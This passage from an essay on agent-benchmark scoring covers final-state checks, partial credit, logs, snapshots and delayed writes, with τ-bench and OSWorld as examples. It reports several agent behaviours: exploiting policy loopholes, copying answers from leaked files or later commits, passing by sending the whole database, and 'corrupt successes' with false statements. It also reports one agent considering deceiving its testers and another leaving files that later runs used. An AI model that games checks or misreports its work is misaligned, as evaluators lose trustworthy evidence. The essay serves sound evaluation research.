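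On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost the same, at 70.1% and 70%. After Anthropic corrected the loopholes and other faults, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4%.

### Why better code doesn't help

Some disputed verdicts are easy to resolve. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench run in which the customer asked to cancel two reservations and wanted the total cost of the others. Those cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The scorer required the figure 1628, which included the reservations the customer was cancelling. The request makes clear which answer belongs in the success set, so correcting one number fixes the scorer.

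Debugging the check cannot resolve the airline loophole. If nobody has decided whether the upgraded and altered booking is in S, the success set, neither a pass nor a fail is the right verdict. A programmer could write a bug-free check for the strict reading of the policy and another for the lenient reading, and the two would give different verdicts on exactly the disputed runs.

This uncertainty affects every number that depends on S. If 500 of 1,000 runs succeed on either reading, 400 fail on either reading and 100 use the loophole, the true success rate is 50% on the strict reading and 60% on the lenient one, and more runs won't close that gap. A scorer that rejects the loophole makes no errors on the strict reading, but on the lenient reading it wrongly fails a sixth of all successes.

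Cao describes a task where this happened. A customer complains about a delayed flight, and the policy allows the agent to offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The clause might make a change or cancellation a condition, or it might only describe the usual order of events. The expected final state in τ²-bench was a $150 certificate and an unchanged reservation. In one run, GPT-5 treated the change as a condition, so it changed the flights and then issued a certificate for exactly $150. It failed because of the flight change. All 12 runs, across three models, failed this task. In the next version, τ³-bench, the maintainers changed the expected outcome so that the agent should issue no certificate.

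The maintainers handled the upgrade loophole by editing the simulated customers and left the policy's wording unchanged. In task 32 the customer now asks for an upgrade followed by a change of flights, and in task 45 the customer refuses any upgrade. Cao objects that these are opposite answers to the same question. That seems too harsh, since a customer who asks for an upgrade and one who refuses it can properly get different results, and both tasks now have a definite success set. But Cao is right that the gap remains for anyone who writes a task about a customer who would accept an upgrade if the agent offered one.

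Cao would add a sentence to the policy telling agents not to propose an upgrade to get around a restriction unless the customer explicitly asks for one. Anthropic's stricter wording rules out every way to get a modification, which would make the expected result of task 32 wrong. Both versions are clear, but they count different outcomes as success. The choice between them depends on how the airline wants to treat its customers, so someone who speaks for the airline has to make it. If nobody can, the designer can accept both outcomes or drop the task.

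### Binary verdicts and partial credit

Even when designers agree on which final states count as success, they disagree about how to score runs that fall short. Binary scoring fails all of these runs equally, while partial credit gives each one points for what it got right. To compare the two, take four conditions for the kettle shop, each worth a quarter of the marks: the kettle is recorded as returned, the right card has received $40, nothing else has changed, and the customer has received a truthful reply.

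| What the agent did | Binary verdict | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correctly | Pass | 1.00 |
| Registered the return, couldn't issue the refund and told the customer so | Fail | 0.75 |
| Everything correctly, but also deleted another customer's order | Fail | 0.75 |
| Nothing | Fail | 0.25 |

Binary scoring does not distinguish an honest but unfinished attempt from one that deletes an order. This version of partial credit doesn't either, and it also rewards an agent for doing nothing, because an idle agent causes no damage.

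Averages of partial credit can mislead too. An agent that completes 60 of 100 runs and does nothing in the other 40 averages 0.70, while one that always stops before the refund averages 0.75 without ever finishing a job. A manager choosing between them would want the binary scores, which are 60% and 0%.

On long tasks, though, binary scores can hide progress. Suppose a task has ten required parts, and an agent's chance of getting each part right doesn't depend on the others. An agent that gets each part right half the time completes the task in about 0.1% of runs, while one that gets each part right 70% of the time completes it in 2.8%. In a test of ten runs, both agents will probably score zero, though the second is much better.

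Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. In its example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but doesn't process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Bercovich would like something similar to a letter grade, to show how a solution improves as the agent gets more time.

Black and colleagues recommend a binary main score, with auxiliary scorers to supply more detail. For long tasks, they suggest separate subtasks alongside one task that covers the whole job. This seems the better default, because the main score is then the share of jobs completed, and developers can still see where the failed runs stopped. In the kettle shop, the auxiliary scorers could record each of the four conditions separately. Nobody would have to decide whether a truthful reply should count as much as a $40 refund, a question on which two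 experts could easily disagree.

Anthropic also mentions hybrid scoring, which a developer can use if they need a single graded number. The kettle shop could give zero to any agent that changes rows it shouldn't, and otherwise award a third of the marks for each of the other conditions. The agent that couldn't issue the refund would get two thirds, while the agent that deleted a stranger's order and the one that did nothing would both get zero.

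## When the final state does not settle the matter

So far, every success set has been a set of final states. This assumes that two runs ending in the same state either both succeed or both fail. If only one of them succeeded, a check of the final state will be wrong about one of the runs, however well it is coded, because it must return the same verdict for both.

A check of the final state can score every run correctly if and only if runs that end in the same state always have the same ground truth. Otherwise, the most accurate check gives all runs that end in the same state the verdict that is right for most of them. If 100 runs end with the correct tables and 27 of them should fail, passing all 100 produces 27 errors, while failing them all produces 73.

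The kettle shop can produce such pairs in at least five ways. In each row below, both runs leave identical orders and refunds tables.

| Task or rule | Run that succeeds | Run that fails | Evidence that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks to return a kettle after the deadline | Refuses and explains why | Never replies | The reply |
| A customer asks what order 1042 cost in total | Answers "$52" | Sends every number in the database | The reply |
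| The agent must verify identity before refunding | Verifies, then refunds | Refunds, then verifies | The order of the actions |
| The agent must leave other orders alone | Changes only order 1042 | Deletes another order, then re-enters it | The changes made on the way |
| The agent must work out the refund from the order and the policy | Reads both | Copies the amount from an answer file the tester left behind | What the agent read |

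The shop's messages table would separate the runs in the first two rows. In τ-bench, however, the conversation is not part of the database.

### Refusals

An agent that does nothing passes the 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks that are impossible by design. But the airline's policy requires the agent to deny requests that break the rules and to transfer the customer to a human when a request is beyond its powers. The bookings end up the same whether the agent explains the rule, crashes, or falsely tells the customer the flight has changed.

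Zhu and colleagues recommend target states complex enough that trivial changes are unlikely to produce them. This is hard when the agent should refuse, because the target state is then the same as the starting state. A designer could combine the forbidden request with a permitted one, so that doing nothing fails, or give the agent a tool that records each refusal and its reason. Otherwise, the scorer has to check the reply itself properly. Zhu and colleagues found that, for some WebArena tasks with no valid answer, the model judge accepted an empty reply as correct. Running an agent that does nothing is an easy way to find such tasks.

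### Answers

Some tasks require the agent only to find an answer, so the database should not change. Other tasks require both an answer and a change to the database. For example, the τ-bench customer who returns the water bottle also wants to know how much two different options would save. To score such tasks, τ-bench multiplies two scores, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database matches the expected one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64".

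A string search accepts any message that contains the string, whatever else it contains. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the expected answer is text copied from the database. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent could pass these by sending the customer the entire database. In real use, this would expose other customers' records. Including the impossible tasks, an agent can pass 40% of the airline tasks without any skill.

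The evidence must therefore include the answer, and the check must limit what else the agent can submit with it. Requiring one value in a named field prevents an agent from passing with a list of every possible answer, or with a sentence like "the total was not $52", which contains the correct string. The designer still has to make the answer hard to guess. An agent that replies "yes" to every yes-or-no question will be right about half the time if the tasks are balanced.

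### Rules about the route

The retail policy in τ-bench tells the agent to first verify the customer's identity by e-mail address, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already given a user ID. The agent must also list the details of any database change and get an explicit yes before making it, but neither step itself changes the database. Yao and colleagues concede that a pass "might be a necessary but not sufficient condition" for success, because an agent could issue a return without asking for confirmation.

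If an agent skips a required identity check before issuing a refund, the final database rows are right only because the customer happened to be genuine. The shop requires the check to stop anyone else from claiming the refund, so skipping it is a fault even when the right person gets the money. To detect the fault, the scorer needs the sequence of actions, with enough detail to show whether verification came before the refund.

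Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined how often a passing score on τ-bench hid faults in the agent's behavior. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 attempted each task four times. GPT-5 also served as the judge, reading the policy, the expected result and the full transcript. It looked for six faults: actions that broke the policy, false statements about the policy, false statements about the data, claims that didn't match the agent's actions, disregard of the customer's wishes, and unanswered questions. Cao and colleagues call a pass with any of these faults a "corrupt success". Depending on the model and domain, 27% to 78% of passes were corrupt successes.

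| Retail tasks | τ-bench score | Score without corrupt successes | Share of failures that τ-bench accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 50% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 47% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 62% |

The last column applies the earlier formula, q = pa + (1 − p)b, to these scores, taking the stricter score as the true success rate p and setting a = 1. By this definition of success, τ-bench accepted at least about half of the failures. It also ranked Mistral above Kimi, while the stricter score puts Kimi first.

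These figures do not measure how often agents broke rules on the way to a correct database. In the airline domain, forbidden actions made up only 35% of GPT-5's faults, 30% of Kimi's and 24% of Mistral's. Most of the other faults were things the agent told the customer or failed to tell them, which a scorer could find in the messages without knowing the order of the actions. The test also counts a small misstatement as heavily as an unauthorised refund, a limitation Cao and colleagues acknowledge.

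The judge seems to have been reliable about the faults it reported. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. This check doesn't measure how many faults the judge missed, and the judge, GPT-5, was scoring its own runs as well as those of other models.

Designers can sometimes make the final state sufficient to show that an agent followed a rule by building the rule into the tools. If an agent in τ-bench names a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. A refund tool could refuse to run before an identity check, so any refund in the final database would show that the check had come first. This is good practice in a real shop, but in a test it keeps designers from learning whether the agent follows the rule when nothing enforces it.

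τ-bench can also check actions and messages directly, but according to *A Matter of TASTE*, most of its tasks leave those checks out of the main score.

### Harm undone and benches restored

Suppose the kettle agent deletes a stranger's order, notices the mistake and re-enters every field exactly. The tables then match those from a clean run. If the warehouse read the orders table while the order was missing, it may not have sent the parcel. If nobody read it, some shops would excuse the mistake and others would still want to know about it. Either way, the scorer needs a record of changes as they happened. Even that record would not show harm that changes nothing, such as opening a stranger's address without a reason.

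Other tasks involve making a temporary change and reversing it. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated laboratory with 35 experiments, in which an agent controls a robot arm and watches through three cameras. In 30 of them, the agent has to determine something, such as the concentration of an acid or the focal length of a lens. In the other five, it has to produce the best result the apparatus allows, such as the strongest bridge. The agent receives a goal but no procedure.

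To succeed at a measuring task, the agent must submit a result within a set tolerance. It must also cite instrument readings that match the environment's record, which the software seals when the agent submits. Finally, it must restore the bench by putting back every part that the goal doesn't use.

These requirements depend on one another. An agent that never moves the arm leaves the bench in order, so a tidy bench is weak evidence of success without an answer. An answer alone could be a guess, although Gao and colleagues vary the hidden quantities enough that the best fixed guess succeeds in only 4% of cases on average. The sealed record links the answer to readings taken during the run.

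Claude Opus 5.5, the best of seven models, succeeded on 41.4% of the tasks. Restoring the bench was one of the weakest stages for the three strongest agents, which passed it in 55% to 79% of the runs that had cleared every earlier stage. A scorer that checked only the answer to a measuring task would have missed failures to restore the bench.

### Where the answer came from

An agent can also get the right result by using information that defeats the purpose of the task. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of this from several testing organisations. Agents found the solutions to security challenges in blog posts, copied bug fixes from later entries in a project's version history, and opened the published dataset containing a test's questions.

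A list of what the agent read can show that it came across the answer, but not whether it would have succeeded without it. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, use the term *success provenance* for whether success depended on information the agent acquired during the test. They measured it by giving models the same questions under three conditions.

In the first condition, the model could consult only the documents that the test permits. In another, the researchers edited one of the documents to include a sentence stating the correct answer. In the last, they included the same sentence but with a wrong answer of the same type and similar length. This last condition matters because any extra text might change a model's behaviour, even if the model never uses the answer in it.

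The 135 questions came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. Each model received its documents in four ways: through a search, a tool, a memory store and messages from another agent. That gave 540 attempts per model in each condition.

| Model | Permitted documents only | Correct answer planted | Wrong answer planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
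| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

Success was 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the correct answer planted than with the wrong one, so it depended on the planted value. Part of that gap arose because the wrong answer lowered the models' scores to 7 to 8 points below those with permitted documents only, which suggests that it misled them.

The planted answers also hid a difference between models. The larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5.0 points with permitted documents only, but trailed by 0.6 points when the correct answer was available. The 0.6-point gap is too small to establish that the ranking reversed.

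Luo and Peng tested whether a scorer could detect this from a single transcript. Their simple detector looks for one document containing most of the words of both the question and the model's answer. It gave a higher score to a run that had needed the planted answer than to an honest success 93% to 97% of the time, where chance is 50%.

They then split the answer across two documents. For example, one might say that a film was dedicated to a person identified only by a code, and the other would match the code to a name. Planting the correct name instead of a wrong one still raised success by 11.8 points for Llama and 14.6 for the larger Qwen model, but the detector's figures fell to 38% and 14% because it now gave higher scores to the honest runs.

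The experiment used small, old models and planted the answers, so it doesn't show how often agents find answers in ordinary tests. It is useful for its method. To show that an agent relied on a piece of information, a tester has to run the task again with that information changed.

Some tasks state which information may count. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) gives the example of asking whether an employee called Morgan could have known by March 5 that a customer was likely to leave. An agent might say yes because of a report dated March 12. Even if yes is the right answer, the report can't justify it. Flynt calls this "state-invalid correctness". GroundEval therefore scores the searches and documents in the agent's log as well as its answer. It also multiplies the total by (1 − v)², where v is the share of the agent's tool calls that break limits on access or date. An agent that breaks them in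 half its calls loses three quarters of its score.

In one of Flynt's test questions, the agent had to find out whether anyone had created a certain page in a company's records. It wrongly said no, without opening the page. Two model judges, which received only the question and the agent's reply, scored the reply 0.9 and 0.85, while GroundEval scored it 0. The example is a good argument against judging by plausibility, but comparing the reply with the known answer would also have caught the error. The agent's answers were wrong in all three of Flynt's worked examples, so none shows a correct answer reached from forbidden evidence. Luo and Peng's experiment is stronger support for checking what an agent read.

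### Adding a log to the final state

Defenders of the final state have a reply to all of this. Suppose the environment includes a log that records every message, every document read and every change, in order, and that the agent cannot edit. The log is still there when the agent stops, so it belongs to the final state. A run that verified the customer before the refund now ends in a different state from one that did so afterwards, and a program can tell them apart:

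*For every refund, the log contains an earlier successful identity check for the same customer in the same session.*

In the notation above, the check now receives both f(r) and a history h(r). It can judge every run correctly as long as no successful run has the same f(r) and h(r) as a failed one.

This reply keeps most of the ideal's appeal. The scorer should still pass a run if and only if it succeeded, and it can still work from stored evidence without trusting the agent's account. EmbodiedLab shows that the approach can work, since its sealed record covers the instruments, the movements of the parts and the robot's actions.

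But accepting this reply also means giving up the original claim. "The ground truth is the final state" was informative because it meant that the agent's route to that state didn't matter. If the state includes the whole route, the claim means only that success depends on what happened during the run, which nobody doubted.

Scoring from the log also gives up a practical advantage of final-state checks. A check of the orders and refunds tables gives the same score to any route that ends in the same state, but a log records every difference between routes. Comparing it line by line with the log of a correct run would bring back the exact matching that final-state checks replaced, so the designer has to pick out the few features of the history that matter.

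A log also helps only with what it records. GroundEval relies on an adapter, software that captures the agent's tool calls. If a developer has already pasted a document into the agent's instructions, the agent can use it without leaving a trace in the log. A record of actions also omits the agent's reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues describe an agent that considers deceiving its testers and then answers honestly. Its actions could be identical to those of an agent that never considered deception. Both runs would count as successes on most tasks, but someone assessing the agent's safety would want to tell them apart.

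Even a complete log cannot answer Luo and Peng's question, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the information. A designer can avoid the question by forbidding the agent to open the answer, since a log can show whether it did. Under this rule, however, an agent that opens the answer by accident will fail even if it could have solved the task unaided.

The ideal therefore still holds as a standard for verdicts, but the evidence needed to apply it varies by task. A grader may need only the final file to judge a simple edit, but needs more than the final state to judge a refund with rules about identity and consent.

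### Reading transcripts as well as outcomes

If designers can state a rule in advance, they can write a test for it, so the best argument for reading transcripts is that they reveal problems nobody anticipated.

The UK AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models attempting 71 security challenges, ten times each. About 30% of one model's transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it usually entered through the tool for submitting answers. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The pass rate counted these refusals as failures, although the model had never tried to solve the challenge. As with WebArena's request limits, the verdicts were accurate but were not evidence that the model lacked the skill.

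Transcripts can also expose faults in the test. Kirgis and colleagues examined runs by 13 models on τ-bench's airline tasks, starting with tasks that almost no agent passed and that stronger agents failed more often. Model judges read the transcripts, and people checked their findings. The researchers concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty: nine had expected results that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

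The important finding is that people who read the transcripts judged half of the tasks to be faulty. Excluding those tasks raised the average chance of passing all five runs of a task from 20.8% to 40.0%, but this increase is mostly arithmetic. The averages imply that the agents scored under 2% on the excluded tasks, so removing that half of the test roughly doubled the average.

In a similar case, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that reviewing logs after the evaluation uncovered a major bug in the software around one of its τ-bench agents. That agent's results had to be discarded.

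Kirgis and colleagues also used transcripts to compare how agents fail. On 13 of the remaining airline tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, another older model, although their scores were similar. An airline would want to know about that difference, but finding it didn't always require a transcript. Giving in led to an improper credit, refund or upgrade, which normally appears in the database, so a scorer that sorted failures by what the agent had changed could have found many of these cases. The difference was missing from the scores mainly because they treated every failure alike.

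Reviewing transcripts takes time and money, and if a model does the reading, somebody has to check its work. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specified behaviour in a transcript is much easier than doing the task, and that reading a few runs closely often teaches more than paying for additional ones. The institute's experience supports this to some extent, because message counts and a keyword search were enough to expose the refusals.

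### Unexpected but valid routes

A more serious objection is that reviewers may penalise an agent for solving a task in a way they didn't expect. Kirgis and colleagues describe the opposing view as "a win is a win", meaning that an agent that finds a shortcut has shown ability and testers shouldn't dictate its methods. They reply that tests are meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed if the environment changed slightly.

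That answer is right about some shortcuts and not others. An agent that copies a bug fix from a later version of the project will have no later version to copy from when it works on a new bug, so its pass predicts little. If the kettle agent finds an obscure but permitted tool that registers the return and the refund together, it can use that tool again. A reviewer should ask whether the shortcut would exist in real work and whether the agent would be allowed to take it, and should not fail a run only because the shortcut was surprising.

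Checks of the final state can also penalise valid routes. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks whose definitions left out a legitimate alternative. The agent's actions met the written criteria for the conversation but failed the database comparison because something in the database had changed. People who read the transcripts could see that the agent deserved to pass.

Good constraints on how an agent works leave most of its choices open. GroundEval specifies what the agent must check and which evidence is off limits, but not the order of its searches. EmbodiedLab's intermediate checks ask, for example, whether the agent has taken enough valid readings, and any sound method passes them. Such constraints can still be too narrow. GroundEval drafts its requirements by observing an agent, so a reviewer has to catch any suitable source that agent missed and any unnecessary one it consulted.

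Testers are also less likely to fail valid routes if they keep investigation separate from scoring. A reader who notices something odd in a transcript can treat it as a reason to examine the task. If that examination reveals a rule worth enforcing, the designer should add it to the instructions and run every agent again. Failing only the runs that somebody happened to read would penalize some agents for a fault that others may share, under a rule none of them had been given.

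## Getting a reliable record of the final state

A scorer works from a record of the final state, such as a query result, a copied file or a saved web page. If the record is wrong, even a correct check can still produce the wrong score. The tester therefore has to choose carefully what to read and when.

### Direct measurements and proxies

Inspect Evals is a public collection of tests that run on the Inspect framework. Its *Evaluation Checklist* requires a validity report for every new test and recommends a review procedure for writing one. That procedure, which SkillsMP's *Evaluation Validity Review* reproduces, ranks evidence by how closely it is tied to the outcome. The best evidence measures the outcome directly. Below that are *proxies*, which a scorer checks because they usually accompany success.

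| Kind of evidence | Example from the review | Equivalent in the kettle shop |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | Running the submitted code on a test set | The $40 row in the refunds table |
| Strong proxy | Finding the correct answer in the reply to an unambiguous question | A success message from the refund tool |
| Weak proxy | Checking that code compiles without running it | A call to the refund tool, whatever the tool returned |

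How a piece of evidence ranks depends on the task. If the task is to make a broken program compile, compiling it measures success directly. The review also treats searching for a string as a weak proxy for most judgements about natural language, but makes an exception for a string that an agent can get only by completing the task, such as a password stored on a server.

Suppose the kettle agent submits the refund form on the shop's website, and a page appears with the words "Refund of $40 confirmed". The website may display that page as soon as it receives the form, before it writes anything to the refunds table. If the write then fails, the page stays on the screen. The page may also repeat the amount from the form when the database holds a different one. The next clerk will find the row in the refunds table, so the scorer should read that row. For tasks that change something, *WebArena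 Verified*, a revision of WebArena that audited every task, checks the data stored behind the website.

(In a real shop, even the row is a proxy, because the bank could still reject the payment. The test has no bank, so there is nothing further to check.)

Relying on a weak proxy for the final state can inflate results. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit security weaknesses in web applications. For one type of attack, its scorer looked for a certain command in the database's log and treated the entry as proof that the command had taken effect, although it showed only that the agent had sent the command. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated results by 32.5 percentage points.

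### The same start for every run

Resetting the environment before each run helps only if every reset produces the same starting state, so the tester should confirm that it does.

*STAGE-Claw* checks that a task's environment is reproducible as part of approving the task. Its tasks involve files, calendars, reminders, notes and e-mail. A checking agent, which neither solves nor edits the task, builds the environment twice from scratch and takes a *snapshot* (a copy of the contents at one moment) each time. Comparing the two snapshots would reveal anything in the setup that varies by itself, such as an appointment placed relative to today's date. The agent combines reproducibility and three other properties into a score out of 100, and a task needs 80 to be approved. Depending on the weights, a task with poor reproducibility might still pass by scoring well on the other properties, so it would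 be safer to require matching snapshots separately.

Two matching rebuilds can also share a mistake. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a setup error in OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a desktop computer. In one task, the agent must paste a picture at the cursor's position in a document. The setup program opened the document and pressed the down arrow eight times to reach the ninth line. If the word processor was still loading, the cursor ended up somewhere else and the agent faced a different task. On a slow machine, this could happen in both rebuilds. XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, changed the setup to wait for the file to open.

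A reset can also miss things that an earlier run left outside the main database, such as a login or a file on a shared server. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) cites an incident at the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent left instructions and files that later runs found and used. The paper also reviews the public documentation of ten agent tests. For eight, the documentation clearly explained how the testers reset the environment or why they deliberately kept its contents, but only three had full evidence for treating their runs as separate. For the other seven, it was not fully clear what the reset covered or how anyone confirmed that it had worked. One person classified the documentation, and the testers may have private safeguards, so the review is evidence about documentation more than about practice.

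Confirming a reset is fairly simple in a small environment like the kettle shop. The tester takes a snapshot after the reset and compares it with the stored starting state before the agent starts.

### Snapshots before and after

The scorer also uses that first snapshot. It records the kettle's original price, and the scorer compares it with the final state to find which rows differ.

Both snapshots should cover everything the agent could have changed, including rows it has no reason to touch. If the tester saves only the rows for order 1042, the record cannot show whether the agent deleted another customer's order. Copying everything is easy for three tables but harder for a disk with half a million files. For a disk that large, the tester can store a short fingerprint of each file, computed from its contents, and keep full copies only of the files whose fingerprints change.

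Some things change without the agent, such as system logs and the times at which programs last ran. Running the environment for a while with an agent that does nothing shows which ones, so the scorer can ignore them. The tester should also stop other activity while taking the snapshot. Otherwise, the snapshot might copy the orders table before a write to both tables and the refunds table after it, recording a combination that never existed.

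Snapshots are worth keeping after scoring. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports four errors in how two public leaderboards recorded and graded runs. The errors came from how parts worked together, such as a grader and the program that archived its inputs, though each part seemed reasonable on its own. None of them caused a crash or an implausible score, so nobody could have spotted them from the scores alone. Finding them took a few days and required no new agent runs, because the stored files were public.

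When a test compares each run with a stored final state, called a *reference end state*, the same paper recommends creating that state by replaying a correct solution through the real environment. Someone who writes the expected rows by hand can easily forget something that the shop's software adds automatically.

### Writes that arrive late

An agent can stop before the environment has finished changing. For example, a refund tool might return "accepted" and queue the payment, with the row appearing in the refunds table a quarter of a second later. A scorer that reads the table before then will wrongly mark the run as failed.

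Casheekar and Tangirala created this situation deliberately. They replayed fixed tool calls without a language model, so only the timing could affect the result. A local service acknowledged each write immediately and applied it after about 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds, with 50 trials at each delay. When the scorer read the state as soon as the service acknowledged the request, it recorded none of the 150 delayed writes as successes. When it waited for the service to finish, it recorded all 150. Identical actions can therefore receive opposite verdicts depending on when the scorer reads the state. Because the delays were part of the design, these counts do not show how common the problem is in published tests.

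The tester can keep asking the service about a particular operation until the service reports that the operation has finished, failed or stopped for good. This is better than a fixed pause, because a pause of 150 milliseconds would have missed every write in the slowest group. To support these checks, Casheekar and Tangirala propose an "open-effects record", a list of the operations that may still be running when the agent stops. Each entry includes something like a job number that the tester can use to look up the result.

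If the service never reports a result, they recommend calling the run unresolved, unless the verdict would be the same whatever the result. For example, if the kettle agent has already refunded the mug by mistake, the run fails even if a row for the kettle appears later, so the scorer can fail it without waiting.

Cancelling unfinished operations also settles the state, but it changes the result. In a third version of the experiment, the researchers cancelled the delayed writes and confirmed the cancellations, and all 150 counted as failures. So the designer has to decide how soon the task requires the change to be complete. An immediate reading is correct if the refund must be in the table when the chat ends, but it could miss a refund that is allowed 24 hours to arrive.

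Late writes can also affect the next run's result. In a further test, two runs shared one service, and a write from the first run could take effect after the second had begun. This changed the second run's result in all 150 pairs with a delay. Resetting the service between runs would not have helped if the write had taken effect after the reset. The researchers therefore waited for the first run's write, restored the starting value and checked it before starting the second run. With these steps, the first run did not interfere with the second in any of the 200 pairs. The safe order is to let the operations finish, record the final state, reset the environment and check the reset.

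Six of the ten tests in the review came with no explanation of what happens to unfinished work before scoring. Two others, τ-bench and ToolSandbox, leave no unfinished work because their tools are ordinary Python functions that complete every change before returning.

### Live websites

Testers can reset an environment they control, but not a website run by somebody else. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported that changes to live websites had broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome browser tasks. Many of the scorers found items on a page by looking for particular labels in its HTML code. In one example from ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a scorer marked an agent's correct actions as wrong because it was still looking for the label "search-date", which the website had removed.

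According to Zhu and colleagues, UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, scored 28 percentage points too low on the browser tasks as a result. This is the largest error the broken tasks could have caused, because they make up 13 of the 46 tasks, or 28%. Either UI-TARS did nearly all 13 correctly, or the figure is an upper limit.

XLANG Lab released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. About ten people had worked for two months on more than 300 reported problems, even though the team had spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before the first release. They updated the code that reads web pages, and in some tasks they replaced checks of a page's structure with checks of its address. They marked tasks that further changes might break, and replaced some websites that blocked automated visitors. They were still working on simulated pages, which would remove the dependence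 on outside websites.

A page's address probably changes less often than its HTML, but it can change. XLANG Lab's own list of faults includes a new address format for Apple's product-comparison page.

The 2025 figures therefore describe an older OSWorld, and the repairs have made comparisons over time harder. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that the July 2025 release changed most of the instructions and scoring functions, and that a further 10% of the instructions have changed since. A higher score may come from a better agent or from a repaired task. The scores on Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page are not comparable with the earlier ones either, because they come from a separate, harder test with 108 much longer tasks. Tests of this kind still produce wrong verdicts, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists fragile scorers among the causes.

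Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the whole environment when a test comes out. WebArena's private copies of a shop and a forum make this possible. A frozen website slowly becomes less like the real web, but a pass continues to mean the same thing. That consistency matters more than realism when people use a test to compare agents over several years.

### Runs spoiled by the infrastructure

Some of the websites in OSWorld blocked agents as bots. An agent that cannot load a page leaves the same final state as one that gives up, so the tester cannot distinguish the two from a snapshot alone and also needs to know why the run ended.

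Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* advises developers to record the reason, and to let unexpected errors stop the program unless there is a clear case for handling them. Code that hides an error can produce false evidence. For example, if the scorer's connection to the kettle shop's database fails and the code returns an empty list, the scorer will find no refund, even if the agent issued one.

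The way a run ended is a poor guide to whether the agent did the task. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same models inside different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools. They measured how often runs ended properly, meaning that the run ended normally and left a state the scorer could read. On ClawMark, a test of office work spread over several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 ended every run properly in one harness but averaged 12 points out of 100. In another harness it ended 53% of its runs properly and averaged 59 points, and nearly a third of those points came from runs that had broken off or left an invalid result.

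How a tester treats an interrupted run should depend on what caused the interruption. Failing every such run would throw away real work, and discarding them all would excuse some failures by the agent. If the tester's server crashed, the tester should repeat the run. If the agent ran out of time, the scorer should judge whatever the agent left behind. If the agent crashed the container by filling the disk, the run should count because the agent caused the failure.

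The tester should decide whether a run is valid before seeing the verdict. Otherwise they may look for reasons to discard failed runs without checking the passing ones as closely. *STAGE-Claw* uses a rule that doesn't depend on the verdict. It reports each model's first valid run on a task, and a run is valid only if the environment was rebuilt correctly and the evaluation finished. It also runs agents one at a time, because two agents editing the same calendar could interfere with each other.

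Runs that never get a verdict still affect what the score means. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 60 pass, 30 fail and 10 crash. Leaving out the crashes gives 67%, but the true figure for all 100 could be from 60% to 70%. If crashes mostly happen in long runs at hard tasks, 67% is probably too high. Reporting the number of crashes along with the score lets readers judge how far off the score could be.

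### When there is no database

Realistic environments take a long time to build. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) reports that AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for testing agents, took about 100,000 lines of code and 14 months. The PayPal team behind the paper tried doing without a database.

Each scenario lists the customer's goal, the facts at the start and the expected final state. One language model simulates the customer and others simulate the tools. Another model, the state tracker, infers from the conversation and tool results so far what a database would now contain. It changes an entry only if a tool reported success. It rereads the whole history after every step, because small mistakes could build up if it only revised its previous answer. At the end, a model judge compares the inferred state and the agent's messages with what the scenario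 expects.

In the kettle shop, the model playing the refund tool would reply "success", and the tracker would record a refund that exists nowhere else. Because the inferred state comes from the tools' replies, checking it can't reveal a false reply. It is at best a strong proxy for a real database. A mistake by the tracker can also mislead the agent, since the simulated tools read the inferred state before they answer. When GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, took over the tracking, the rate of invented information in tool replies rose from 1.3% to 3.6%.

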